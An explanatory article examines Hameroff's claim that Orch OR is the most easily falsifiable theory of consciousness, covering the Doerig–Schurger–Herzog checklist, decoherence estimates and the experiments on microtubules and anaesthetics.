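# Stuart Hameroff's claim that Orch OR is the most easily falsifiable theory of consciousness

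## What Orch OR says, and the 2020 checklist it failed

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness that the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have developed since the mid-1990s. On their account, conscious moments are quantum events in microtubules, the protein cylinders that form part of the internal skeleton of neurons and other cells. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, assessed thirteen theories against a checklist and found that Orch OR failed the first item. Hameroff (2021), in *'Orch OR' is the most complete, and most easily falsifiable theory*, replied that no rival is more complete or easier to falsify, meaning to refute by a possible observation.

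### From superposition to a conscious moment

Penrose and Hameroff came to the theory from different problems. In his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose argued that human understanding cannot be the output of any computation. His argument, which remains contested, starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that people can see that such statements are true, so their minds must do something that no set of rules does. He therefore needed a physical process that no computer could imitate.

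Hameroff wanted to know how anaesthetic gases switch off consciousness while sparing much of the brain's other activity. He recounts in *Orch OR*, a page on his laboratory's website, that he was modelling microtubules as molecular computers when someone asked how that information processing would explain consciousness. He had no answer, and the questioner sent him to Penrose's book. Penrose had proposed a quantum mechanism for consciousness but had not identified where in the brain it could occur.

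The mechanism concerns a gap in quantum theory. A particle can exist in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives, such as being here and being there. Schrödinger's equation describes how a superposition changes, smoothly and predictably. But a measurement always finds the particle in one place. Physicists call this change collapse or reduction, and they disagree about what happens when it occurs. Penrose's proposal, close to an earlier one by the physicist Lajos Diósi, is objective reduction, in which gravity makes a superposition collapse by itself, whether or not anyone measures it. Mass curves space and time, so a mass in two places at once amounts to two slightly different space-times. Penrose takes that combination to be unstable, with one of the two space-times disappearing sooner the more they differ.

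*Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose's long 2014 review of the theory, describes how this could happen in a neuron. A microtubule is about 25 nanometres wide and is built from the protein tubulin. Each neuron has roughly a billion tubulins, and each tubulin contains rings of atoms whose electrons spread out in shared clouds. The clouds form dipoles, which can point in either of two directions. (Early versions of the theory relied on electric dipoles; the 2014 review leans towards magnetic ones, which come from electron spin.) A tubulin whose dipoles point both ways at once works like a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. Electrons are too light to have much gravitational effect. Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, and when electrons shift by a nanometre, they drag nearby carbon nuclei a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about the width of a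 nucleus.

The superposition then grows as more tubulins join a single entangled quantum state, which can spread into neighbouring neurons through open channels called gap junctions. While a neuron is gathering its incoming signals, those signals set the states of its tubulins, which is the "orchestration" in the theory's name. Together the tubulins carry out a quantum computation. When the superposition reaches Penrose's threshold, it collapses, every tubulin in it settles into one definite state, and a moment of conscious experience occurs. The settled states affect whether the neuron fires, which is how the conscious moment influences behaviour. Then the cycle starts again.

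On this view, collapses happen everywhere, in rocks and air as well as in brains. Hameroff and Penrose treat the ordinary ones as "proto-conscious" events with no meaning or content, because the surroundings trigger them at random. Full consciousness needs a superposition that carries organised information and stays isolated from its surroundings until it reaches the threshold by itself. A superposition in warm, wet material usually undergoes decoherence, losing its quantum behaviour through contact with its surroundings. Whether microtubules can delay this for long enough is a question for experiment.

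It is debatable how much of this belongs to the core of the theory. McQueen (2023), a philosopher at Chapman University, calls Orch OR a work in progress that allows variants. He reduces the core to two claims: collapse is a real physical event that has something to do with gravity, and consciousness depends on orchestrated collapses in microtubules.

### How long a collapse takes

Penrose's threshold comes with a formula:

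τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here τ is the average time a superposition lasts, ħ is the reduced Planck constant (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two superposed arrangements of mass. If one arrangement is a shifted copy of the other, E_G is the energy needed to pull the two copies apart against their mutual gravity, from perfect overlap to their actual separation. As with the decay of a radioactive atom, any single collapse may come sooner or later than the average.

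A large E_G means a quick collapse. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a ten-kilogram cat, both alive and dead, would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Conscious moments should fall somewhere between. Suppose they come 40 times a second, at the rhythm of the gamma waves that electrodes pick up from an alert brain. Each superposition then has 25 milliseconds to collapse, and the formula gives

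E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J.

A collapse after half a second takes twenty times as long and needs a twentieth of that energy, about 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. The thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature is around a trillion times larger than the 25-millisecond value. Hameroff and Penrose do not see this as a problem, since in their scheme E_G sets the timing of the collapse and does not have to push anything.

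Hameroff and Penrose then use the energy to estimate how much of the brain a collapse involves. For one carbon nucleus displaced by slightly more than its own radius, they put the self-energy at roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius, which they set at 2.5 femtometres. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a collapse after 25 milliseconds requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. They calculate that about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins would supply the necessary mass, compared with 10⁹ for a collapse after half a second. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, the faster collapse involves 20,000 neurons, within the range several neuroscientists have proposed for the number of cells active in a conscious thought.

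Hameroff and Penrose call these numbers extremely rough, with good reason. Their two tubulin counts differ by a factor of twenty, as they would if energy were proportional to the number of tubulins. But elsewhere in the review they say that energy depends on the square of the mass in a fully coherent displacement. In that case, the count for the slower collapse would be smaller by a factor of only four or five.

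The original 25-millisecond scheme requires a superposition to survive for a very long time by the standards of warm matter. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added an alternative based on beats, the slow throb heard when two nearly identical notes sound together. Two quantum states oscillating at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would produce a beat of 40 hertz. Consciousness could follow the beat while each superposition lasted only about a hundred-millionth of a second. This requires a much larger E_G, which they estimate would involve roughly a billion neurons, or one percent of the brain. They keep both versions and describe the newer one as tentative. An experiment that ruled out 25-millisecond superpositions in microtubules would therefore not rule out the much briefer ones in the newer version.

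### Why a checklist

Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog worked on visual perception at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and Aaron Schurger was a psychologist at Chapman University. They complained that consciousness research had dozens of theories that could not all be right, many more than other natural sciences have at one time, and that the theories' inventors seldom compared them. They suspected that the field lacked agreed rules for how data should count for or against a theory, and they offered a first set.

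They set aside the metaphysics. Researchers can observe that people wake up every morning, and that a picture can be visible in one experiment and invisible in the next, without defining consciousness or deciding whether it reduces to physics. "Obviously, there is something to explain," they write. Anyone who claims support from such data should be able to meet the criteria, whatever they believe about the mind.

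The paper's long-term aim was to have fewer theories, each with predictions that would exclude some of the others. Falsifiability is therefore one of its purposes, but it is not one of the four criteria and comes up directly in only one of them, the unfolding argument. So a theory could fail one of the criteria and still be easy to falsify.

### The four criteria

Doerig and colleagues begin with paradigm cases, phenomena that have a conscious and an unconscious version. Their main example is visual masking. An experimenter flashes an arrow on a screen and follows it with a larger arrow that hides it. Viewers see only the second arrow and report which way it points. They respond faster when the hidden arrow pointed the same way, so their brains must have processed it. This processing without awareness is the unconscious alternative. With the right interval between the two arrows, viewers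 see the first one on about half the trials, and a theory should identify what differs between those trials and the rest.

Many striking effects do not qualify as paradigm cases. In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel that a fake hand belongs to them, but they are conscious throughout, and only what they are conscious of changes. Explaining one paradigm case is also not enough. A network of six neurons can reproduce binocular rivalry, in which perception flips between different images shown to the two eyes, but nobody considers it a model of consciousness. If a theory has no paradigm cases, the criterion still allows its defenders to give a principled argument that the theory is about consciousness itself.

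The unfolding argument applies to theories that tie consciousness to feedback between neurons. Mathematicians have proved that networks can, with or without feedback, approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. If surgeons replaced a patient's visual cortex with an implant that had no feedback but responded to every input exactly as the old tissue did, the patient would behave as before and report no change. If conscious vision requires feedback, the patient would have lost it, and no experiment could reveal the loss. Doerig and colleagues ask defenders of such theories to explain how any experiment could support or falsify them.

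This is also what critics of the checklist objected to most. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021), a commentary in the same journal, argues that most of the criteria are not neutral between theories because they focus on whether two systems function alike. The objection has force, because someone who believes that consciousness depends on how a system works inside will not accept that identical behaviour settles whether two systems are both conscious.

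The small network argument applies to any theory whose mechanism can be built from very few parts. For many theories, fewer than ten neurons are enough. If defenders deny that such a network is conscious, they concede that the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness. Requiring more neurons does not fix this, because a million neurons all doing the same thing behave like one. If defenders accept that the network is conscious, they move towards panpsychism, the view that all or most things are conscious to some degree. They then need a rule for where consciousness stops, and no data can check that rule because there are no masking experiments on ten-neuron networks. Large networks raise a related problem. If ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain contains billions of conscious parts, and defenders have to explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness.

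The last criterion, the other systems argument, requires a theory to say which things besides awake humans are conscious. Doerig and colleagues show a brain scan of a patient who lives a normal life with strongly reduced brain volume. A theory that locates consciousness in loops between the thalamus and the cortex has to specify what does the same job in that brain, and whether anything does it in an animal with no thalamus. They compare the problem to explaining Microsoft Word by pointing to the code of its Windows version. That code is enough to run the program, but the Mac version works without it.

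The criteria are hard to meet together because a mechanism precise enough to determine whether octopuses or machines are conscious is usually simple enough to build from a handful of neurons.

### How IIT, GWT and Orch OR scored

Doerig and colleagues summarise their judgments in a coloured table, which they describe as their own interpretation and an invitation to discuss. Two of the theories in the table have large followings in neuroscience.

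According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is integrated information, measured by phi, a number that researchers compute from a system's causal structure. Phi is zero in any network without feedback. IIT does well on paradigm cases, because a masked arrow counts as unconscious when its representation lies outside the network that determines phi. Doerig and colleagues think IIT may do best of all the theories on other systems, with precise predictions about what is conscious and how much. Its main problem is the unfolding argument. Of two systems that behave identically, one can have zero phi and the other an arbitrarily high phi, and a system could report seeing a cat while, by IIT's account, experiencing the smell of ham. IIT also faces both network arguments. Its proponents accept that two neurons connected in a loop are conscious. The theory assigns consciousness to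 whichever system has the highest phi "locally", and on one reading of that word only the universe as a whole would be conscious.

Global workspace theory (GWT) holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain. Groups of neurons compete, and the winner's signal reaches all the rest. In masking experiments, activity does spread further through the cortex when people see the target. The unfolding argument doesn't apply to GWT, because engineers could build a broadcasting system in many ways, with or without feedback. GWT also gives a clear rule for other systems, which is that those with a workspace are conscious. Its main fault is that this rule includes too much. Two outlying neurons connected to a small central loop would satisfy the definition, and the immune system arguably has a workspace too, but few of GWT's supporters want to call either conscious.

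Some critics found these verdicts unfair. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness* argues that GWT is meant to supplement neuroscience and explain why brain-like systems are conscious, so tiny networks are irrelevant. In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau question why Doerig and colleagues applied the small network argument to some theories but not to others whose mechanisms also look easy to miniaturise. So the scores involve a good deal of judgment, and no theory meets every criterion.

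Orch OR fails on paradigm cases. Doerig and colleagues group it with neural Darwinism, Gerald Edelman's theory that consciousness consists in binding information into a single percept. They argue that both theories approach consciousness through something else. Orch OR links consciousness to understanding, and understanding to quantum mechanics. Their written case against Orch OR, in an appendix, does not mention unfolding, small networks or other systems.

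They make two objections. One is that Orch OR has no unconscious alternative, because its collapses probably also occur in unconscious processing. They make a similar objection to neural Darwinism, and support it with experiments in which people bind the parts of an object together without awareness. For Orch OR they cite no experiments and say only that such collapses are probable. Hameroff and Penrose would disagree, since they define an orchestrated collapse as a conscious moment. Their 2014 review also allows for unconscious processing, either as quantum computation that never reaches the threshold or as neural activity outside a zone of synchronised neurons that moves around the brain. But a definition is not a paradigm case. To apply the theory to masking, someone would have to show that collapses occur on the trials where a viewer sees the first arrow and not on the others.

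The other objection concerns anaesthesia, which is Hameroff's own field and a paradigm case by anyone's standard. Doerig and colleagues accept there is evidence that anaesthetics damp quantum vibrations in microtubules. But the drugs' quantum effects may simply alter neural processing, with no link between collapse and consciousness. Disturbed microtubules could change how neurons fire, and that change could cause unconsciousness. An experiment that measures only the damping would give the same result whether this account or Orch OR were true. This is the more damaging of the two objections, because it applies to the evidence that Hameroff's side has tried hardest to collect. Doerig and colleagues add in passing that there is nothing like a consensus that orchestrated collapses can happen in the brain.

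They do not recommend abandoning Orch OR, or any other theory that fails a criterion, since a simple fix might exist. They ask its defenders for a reason to think that the theory is about consciousness itself and not about something that merely accompanies it.

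## Hameroff's reply and his comparison with rival theories

The three-page commentary appeared in the same journal issue as the checklist. In its abstract, Hameroff restates the theory and ends with milder versions of the two claims in his title, writing that Orch OR "has broad explanatory power, and is easily falsifiable".

*The Brain Microbiota as It Relates to the Orch OR Theory* (Ruggiero, 2021) describes how Hameroff supports those claims. The commentary presents five paradigm cases and proposes an experiment with anaesthetic gases.

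### The five paradigm cases

Ruggiero does not name the five cases, nor does Hameroff in his abstract. Anaesthesia is almost certainly one, since it is Hameroff's speciality and one of the commentary's keywords. It is less certain that all five are paradigm cases in the sense Doerig and colleagues intended. Ruggiero proposes a sixth, the bacteria that he believes live in healthy human brains. Bacteria may affect how a brain works, but they are not a phenomenon with conscious and unconscious versions. He seems to use "paradigm case" for anything a theory of consciousness should take into account, so his count of five is weak evidence that Hameroff supplied the missing unconscious alternative.

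Hameroff's essay for the website IAI, *Quantum collapse holds the key to consciousness*, shows how he would build the case from anaesthesia. It describes how surgical teams routinely record evoked potentials, the nervous system's electrical responses to stimulation, during spine surgery. The signals stay strong in fully unconscious patients, whose ion channels keep opening and whose neurons' membranes keep changing voltage. This looks like an unconscious alternative, because the brain is processing signals while the patient experiences nothing. Hameroff concludes that consciousness must depend on something other than membrane activity.

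To identify that something, he asks where the gases act. Hameroff (2022), in *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, notes that anaesthetic gases, which include ethers, nitrous oxide and the inert element xenon, have little chemistry in common. But all are non-polar, and they are more potent the better they dissolve in oily surroundings, a pattern known as the Meyer–Overton correlation. He argues that decades of research found no similar match between potency and effects on membrane receptors. Tubulin has oily regions lined with the same rings of atoms that Orch OR relies on, so he takes it to be the likely target.

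The first step of this argument is the weakest. Evoked potentials show that signals still reach the brain, but not that the brain then processes them as it would in a waking patient. A supporter of GWT would expect the signal to arrive and the broadcast to fail. Orch OR can try to explain the difference between waking and anaesthetised patients, but theories based only on membranes and synapses can explain it too. Evidence for Orch OR in particular would be an unconscious patient whose brain still broadcast information normally while the quantum effects in microtubules had stopped.

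Anaesthesia is also only part of what a theory of consciousness has to explain. Doerig and colleagues distinguish the state of consciousness, such as being awake or anaesthetised, from its content, such as seeing an arrow or missing it. A viewer in a masking experiment is awake, with no drug in the microtubules, and still misses the first arrow on half the trials. Even if Orch OR fully explained anaesthesia, that would not explain the missed arrows.

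Hameroff could draw an argument about the content of consciousness from experiments that Doerig and colleagues cite, in which the brain goes on combining successive images unconsciously for up to 450 milliseconds. Orch OR allows a superposition to build for about half a second before it collapses, so a defender could identify the unconscious interval with the build-up and the percept with the collapse. The theory's more familiar rate of 40 conscious moments a second fits less well, because eighteen such moments would pass before the viewer saw anything of those images. Testing this idea would require a way to detect collapses in a person's brain.

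### What would refute the theory

On his laboratory's website, Hameroff gives a two-part refutation condition and cites the commentary for it. Orch OR fails if researchers find no quantum effects in microtubules, or if they find such effects and anaesthetics do not dampen them. The reasoning has the form of a conditional:

If Orch OR is true, then microtubules sustain quantum effects under the conditions of a living body, and anaesthetics dampen those effects.

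The theory is false if either half of the prediction is false, but confirming both halves would not prove it, because other theories could predict the same results. *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023), a review that repeats Hameroff's condition, says experimental proof would be among the strongest support the theory could have. How strong that support would be depends on how surprising the results would be if Orch OR were wrong.

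The first half of the prediction is easy to satisfy if "quantum effects" is read loosely, because many proteins fluoresce and fluorescence is a quantum process. Hameroff means something stronger. He writes that microtubules must sustain "functional quantum states" across space and time, but he gives no minimum distance or duration, so his supporters could answer any negative result by saying that the effect was too brief for the instruments. The 2023 review sets a stricter condition, quantum interference, which occurs only when alternatives coexist in superposition. Ruggiero is more specific still, describing the proposed experiment as a search for the damping of "quantum interference beats" in tubulin and microtubules. An experiment could find fluorescence but no interference, so the wording could decide whether the theory passes.

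Hameroff's own account of anaesthetics makes a pass on the second half likely whether or not Orch OR is true. In his 2022 paper he writes that the gases bind in large amounts to oily regions inside molecules all over the body. Gas molecules lodged next to tubulin's rings could easily disturb the rings' optical behaviour even if this has nothing to do with consciousness. His laboratory plans a stricter comparison, between each gas's potency in dampening the effect and its potency in making people and animals unresponsive. A clear mismatch would be hard to explain away, while a match would make the effect, in Hameroff's words, at least "a presumptive correlate of consciousness". But since anaesthetic potency follows solubility in oil, the gases' effects on other proteins with oily pockets might follow the same order.

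So the condition tests the theory's claims about microtubules but leaves much of the theory untested. Microtubules could pass both tests even if gravity never collapses a superposition, because neither test measures gravity or the time τ that Penrose's formula predicts. Physicists can test gravitational collapse separately, without using brains. The claim that an orchestrated collapse is a moment of experience is harder to test. Even if researchers could detect every collapse in a brain, they would still have to rely on people's reports to learn which ones came with experience, as they do for every other theory.

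Hameroff can fairly call Orch OR "easily falsifiable" in the sense that laboratories can run his experiment with existing equipment, but the phrase is less accurate if it means that the experiment could disprove everything distinctive about the theory.

### A brain with its microtubules replaced

Doerig and colleagues did not use the unfolding argument against Orch OR in their written case. Michel and Lau ask why they did not apply it to two other theories that depend on particular brain tissue, one based on loops between the thalamus and the cortex and the other on NMDA synapses, a type of connection between neurons. The same question arises for Orch OR if the implant in the unfolding argument replaces all of a patient's neurons and contains neither microtubules nor anything with the same quantum function. The patient would still give the same reports, but according to Orch OR would no longer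 have the experience they describe.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) turns this worry into a general rule. Experimenters infer what people experience from what they say and do, while a theory predicts it from what is happening inside them. If engineers can alter the inside so that the prediction changes but the inference does not, the two disagree. Then either the theory is already false, or its defenders must reject the inference, which leaves no experiment that can test the theory. The paper is mainly about IIT but extends the point to any theory based on a system's physical causal structure. Orch OR has much the same problem because it makes experience depend on a physical process that reports need not reveal. GWT avoids the problem because it requires only that the altered system broadcast information.

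Penrose's half of the theory provides a reply that is not available to IIT. If human understanding is not computable, then devices that only compute could not reproduce everything a person does, so the replacement would eventually show in the patient's behaviour. Doerig and colleagues describe the non-computable ingredient as an element of chance, but chance would not help this reply much, because engineers can add a source of random numbers to a machine. Hameroff, however, writes that the outcome of a collapse is neither random nor algorithmic, and that "Platonic values" built into the universe influence it.

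Even that version offers only a narrow escape. Every experiment yields a finite list of inputs and outputs, which fits in a lookup table whatever process produced it. A device could in principle reproduce a thousand button presses from a masking study without any non-computable ingredient. Penrose's argument concerns what people could understand without limit, and that ability is not in the data that Doerig and colleagues want theories to explain.

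### How small a network could be conscious

Orch OR handles small networks better than IIT or GWT does. The following argument is based on Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 estimates, but Hameroff does not make it in the commentary's abstract.

At a billion tubulins per neuron, ten neurons contain ten billion. If one in a thousand takes part in a superposition, that makes ten million. Hameroff and Penrose think a collapse after 25 milliseconds requires twenty billion. If gravitational energy is proportional to the number of tubulins, the ten-neuron superposition would take 2,000 times as long to collapse, or 50 seconds. If the energy depends on the square of the mass instead, it would take more than a day. Warm tissue would almost certainly destroy the superposition first. Under Orch OR, the network is therefore unconscious for a physical reason that was in the theory from the start, whereas GWT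 needs an extra rule to exclude its smallest workspaces.

But this depends on the share of tubulins that take part, which nobody has measured. If all of them took part, ten neurons would reach the threshold in about 50 milliseconds, and a suitably organised network could have twenty conscious moments a second. Under the theory, such a network is unlikely but possible.

Orch OR may also offer a solution to the related problem of large networks, where a brain seems to contain billions of conscious parts. In Orch OR, tubulins that share one entangled state collapse together, so entanglement could mark the boundary of a single consciousness. IIT has to draw that boundary by comparing values of phi. The entanglement solution works only if a brain has one large entangled state at a time, or if something selects one of several.

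### Other animals, machines and rocks

All animal cells contain microtubules, so their presence alone does not show which animals are conscious. Hameroff (2022) stresses that neurons have an especially prominent and unusually arranged internal skeleton. He also admires single cells that do without synapses, such as the paramecium, which swims, learns and finds mates. In the IAI essay he adds that slime moulds can solve travelling salesman problems, which involve finding a short route through many points. He uses these organisms as evidence that microtubules process information. He writes that most people would say the organisms are not conscious, and asks how anyone could tell.

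This is a candid answer, but it falls short of what Doerig and colleagues want. Orch OR has a rule in principle (a system is conscious if it produces orchestrated collapses), but applying it to an octopus would require measurements that nobody has made in a human. IIT and GWT are also hard to apply in practice, but their supporters can at least examine a wiring diagram for feedback or a workspace.

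Hameroff is more definite about computers. *Neuroscience needs a revolution*, a short statement of his position on the website of the research network OMCAN, groups together IIT, the neural version of GWT and other mainstream theories. It argues that they all treat neurons as simple units, like those AI emulates, that work only through their membranes and synapses. It suggests that such "zombie neurons" may be suitable only for non-conscious functions. The grouping is unfair to IIT, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, not the program it runs, so a computer that imitated a brain perfectly need not have the brain's phi.

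Hameroff's 2022 paper also estimates the computing power he thinks the simple picture leaves out. A hundred billion neurons, each with a thousand synapses working 100 times a second, perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each neuron's billion tubulins switched states ten million times a second, one neuron would match that figure, and the whole brain would reach 10²⁷. This calculation assumes that every switch carries useful information. Even if it were right, a sufficiently large computer could still match the brain's computing power, so the claim that ordinary computers are unconscious has to depend on collapse.

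Orch OR allows for conscious machines. Under the theory, an artificial device that produced orchestrated collapses would be conscious, but a chatbot running on ordinary chips would not be, however well it talked. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat theories that require a particular material as constraints on which systems can have the organisation that consciousness needs. In their illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. Someone who accepted Orch OR could ignore most of the evidence about what the models do and consider only their hardware.

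Orch OR faces the same problem with panpsychism as IIT, because collapses also happen in rocks and air. Hameroff and Penrose hold that biology evolved a way to orchestrate collapses, and Hameroff compares ordinary collapses to an orchestra tuning up and orchestrated ones to music. But in 2022 he writes that each collapse at Penrose's threshold brings a "quale", a unit of phenomenal experience, and that these units are random and disconnected in ordinary surroundings. On that description, some kind of experience is everywhere, and orchestration only makes it rich and coherent.

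The distinction between noise and music makes his position more plausible than the claim that rocks have thoughts, but he still has to say how much organisation turns scattered qualia into a conscious moment. IIT at least has a number for this, even if critics find the choice of number arbitrary. No masking experiment can check where the line falls in either theory.

### Whether "most complete" answers the checklist

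Orch OR covers an unusual range, from the geometry of space-time through atomic nuclei and proteins to the firing of neurons, and it offers an account of why there is experience at all. *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* (2022) singles out Orch OR and IIT as major theories of the physical basis of consciousness, and describes GWT and several others as more concerned with cognition or with brain activity that accompanies consciousness. Hameroff therefore has a case against GWT as an account of the physical basis of consciousness.

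The case against IIT is weaker. The same paper objects that Orch OR typically addresses how consciousness arises, while a theory should also quantify how much consciousness a system has and describe what it consists of. Penrose's formula gives the timing of a collapse, but nobody can use it to tell whether the resulting experience is of the colour red or the smell of coffee. IIT tries to derive both the amount and the character of an experience. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), a review of quantum theories, finds a significant conceptual gap between Orch OR's account of large-scale quantum effects and higher-level aspects of consciousness such as perception and self-awareness. That gap includes masking and binocular rivalry.

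The OMCAN statement lists other things that Hameroff thinks mainstream neuroscience cannot explain or treat, including memory, conscious action in real time and Alzheimer's disease. Explaining or treating these would make Orch OR a more useful theory of the brain, but it would not answer Doerig and colleagues, because a theory can explain many things that happen in conscious people without explaining why they are conscious. Doerig and colleagues give insight, one of Orch OR's main subjects, as an example of a process that researchers study without an unconscious alternative. Breadth would count if Hameroff used one mechanism to predict when people see a masked arrow, when the image changes in rivalry and when a patient loses consciousness.

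### The authors' response

In *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2021) found that the commentators broadly agreed on the need for an unconscious alternative but disagreed about the other criteria. They write that the liveliest dispute was over first-person data, and how far consciousness research needs information that people's reports do not contain. Their summary of the exchange does not mention Orch OR.

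Two of the other commentaries give Hameroff some support in that dispute. In *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power*, Fahrenfort and van Gaal reject identical behaviour as a test. If they are right, a patient with no microtubules and unchanged reports would not count against Orch OR. *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021) rejects the plan to collect data while setting aside the question of why there is experience, which Hameroff has always put first.

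Neither objection addresses the criterion that Orch OR failed. Fahrenfort and van Gaal want to judge theories by how well their mechanisms explain the evidence, and by that standard Hameroff still needs to connect collapses to what people see and fail to see.

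## Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics since the reply

For Orch OR to pass Hameroff's test, microtubules must sustain quantum effects and anaesthetics must dampen them. Many physicists thought the first condition could not be met long before he proposed the test, because of a calculation that the cosmologist Max Tegmark published in 2000.

### How long a superposition could last

Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Ions and water molecules constantly jostle the microtubule, and the further apart the superposed states are, the sooner this jostling destroys the superposition.

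Hameroff and two colleagues replied to Tegmark in the same journal in 2002. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, side with them, writing that Tegmark had assumed the superposed states were tens of nanometres apart when Orch OR requires only femtometres. The reply also accounted for tubulin's electrical properties and shielding from the surroundings. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* gives the revised decoherence time as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, while Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, put the lower end at 10⁻⁶ seconds.

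In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), Michael Wiest, the neuroscientist who led the work on rats, also objects that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, which living cells avoid by burning energy. Older models suggested that a steady energy supply could make electric dipoles oscillate together even in warm material. A later analysis of one such model concluded that body temperature is too cold for this to produce useful quantum states. Wiest answers that the analysis treated one-dimensional chains, not tubes.

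If the 2002 reply is right, superpositions last long enough for only one version of Orch OR. The original version needs them to last 25 milliseconds, 250 times longer than the longest revised estimate. The version based on beats needs only about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which every revised estimate allows, though Tegmark's figure is 100,000 times too short.

A newer estimate falls between those of the two camps. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) starts from the finding that water in a gap of 1.5 nanometres can weaken electrical forces about fourteen times as much as ordinary water does. In the paper's model, the decoherence rate falls with the square of that factor, which lengthens Tegmark's decoherence time to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, still 500 times too short for the beat version. The estimate also assumes that water in the crevices of a protein behaves like water between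 sheets of boron nitride and graphite, where physicists made the measurement.

All these figures are calculations. Sergi and colleagues write that experimenters have observed coherence times in the range given in the 2002 reply, but Echternach says that nobody has yet measured the decoherence time in intact microtubules. He adds that the electrical experiments often cited in the theory's favour come largely from one group and have not yet been independently replicated.

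### The search for a single anaesthetic target

The second part of Hameroff's test draws on the Meyer–Overton correlation between an anaesthetic's potency and its solubility in oil. Wiest stresses that the correlation holds over several orders of magnitude, which he takes as a sign that anaesthetics act mainly on one kind of molecule. As further evidence, he points out that half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane together have the same effect as a full dose of either, even though isoflurane strongly activates GABA receptors, which quieten neurons, and cyclopropane hardly affects them. He also cites a 2008 analysis which found that no combination of ion channels could explain the whole pattern.

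However, that analysis concerned immobility. Researchers usually measure the potency of inhaled anaesthetics by the concentration that stops a patient or animal from moving in response to a painful stimulus. A drug could stop movement and abolish consciousness through different mechanisms, so the correlation does not necessarily show where consciousness arises.

The argument also cannot exclude membrane receptors. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute, because mice with defective ones partly resist isoflurane. Researchers may underestimate this contribution when they use one common mutation. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, found that receptors with this mutation still respond to isoflurane. If mutant mice still lose consciousness, these receptors may be part of the reason.

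The specific prediction for microtubules comes from computer models. In 2017 Travis Craddock, Hameroff and colleagues simulated anaesthetic molecules in the oily pockets of tubulin. According to Khan and colleagues, how much each drug disrupted tubulin's high-frequency vibrations predicted its potency, and all eight anaesthetics followed the Meyer–Overton pattern. Wiest argues that no other candidate target can reproduce the correlation in this way.

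The model gave experimenters something to look for, but it could not test Orch OR, because a failed simulation would have shown only that these vibrations were the wrong ones. Its ranking of the drugs may also reflect only their solubility in oil. Hameroff's proposed experiment has the same weakness.

### Light in purified microtubules

The experiment closest to Hameroff's proposal took place at Princeton, and Hameroff and Penrose co-authored the paper. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin and illuminated them with ultraviolet light. Tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, absorbs this light and glows. The energy can also pass to neighbouring molecules, and the team attached a dye that captures it when it comes close. The more dye they used, the sooner the glow faded, and from this they calculated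 how far the energy travelled.

The distance was 6.6 nanometres, compared with 4 in loose tubulin and no more than about 1.5 in a simulation based on the standard theory of energy transfer. Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, reduced it to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. Khan and colleagues count these results as a success for both of Hameroff's predictions. They add that a research programme funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation tested several theories and found confirmatory evidence only for Orch OR.

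Kalra and colleagues also tried picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, and it too reduced the transfer of energy to the dye. They mention this in their discussion without giving the data. The result suggests that the dampening has little to do with anaesthesia, since a convulsant can also produce it, but it does not violate Hameroff's condition, which covers only anaesthetics.

The researchers explain the anaesthetics' effect classically. The drugs probably change how strongly the protein screens the electrical forces between neighbouring molecules. In simulations, drug molecules bound weakly to 16 sites on tubulin, with no site clearly favoured. The surprising distance may arise because the standard theory treats molecules as points, which becomes inaccurate when they are very close together. That distance, 6.6 nanometres, is slightly less than the width of one tubulin pair, the microtubule's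 building block, whereas Orch OR needs a state that spans at least thousands of neurons.

If the anaesthetics had had no effect, Orch OR would have failed the second part of the test as Hameroff wrote it. Its defenders could still have replied that the theory concerns dipoles or spins in a living brain, not ultraviolet energy in a test tube. The same distinction limits how much the positive result supports the theory. Energy can hop from place to place in a protein for several nanoseconds without ever being in a superposition that lasts that long.

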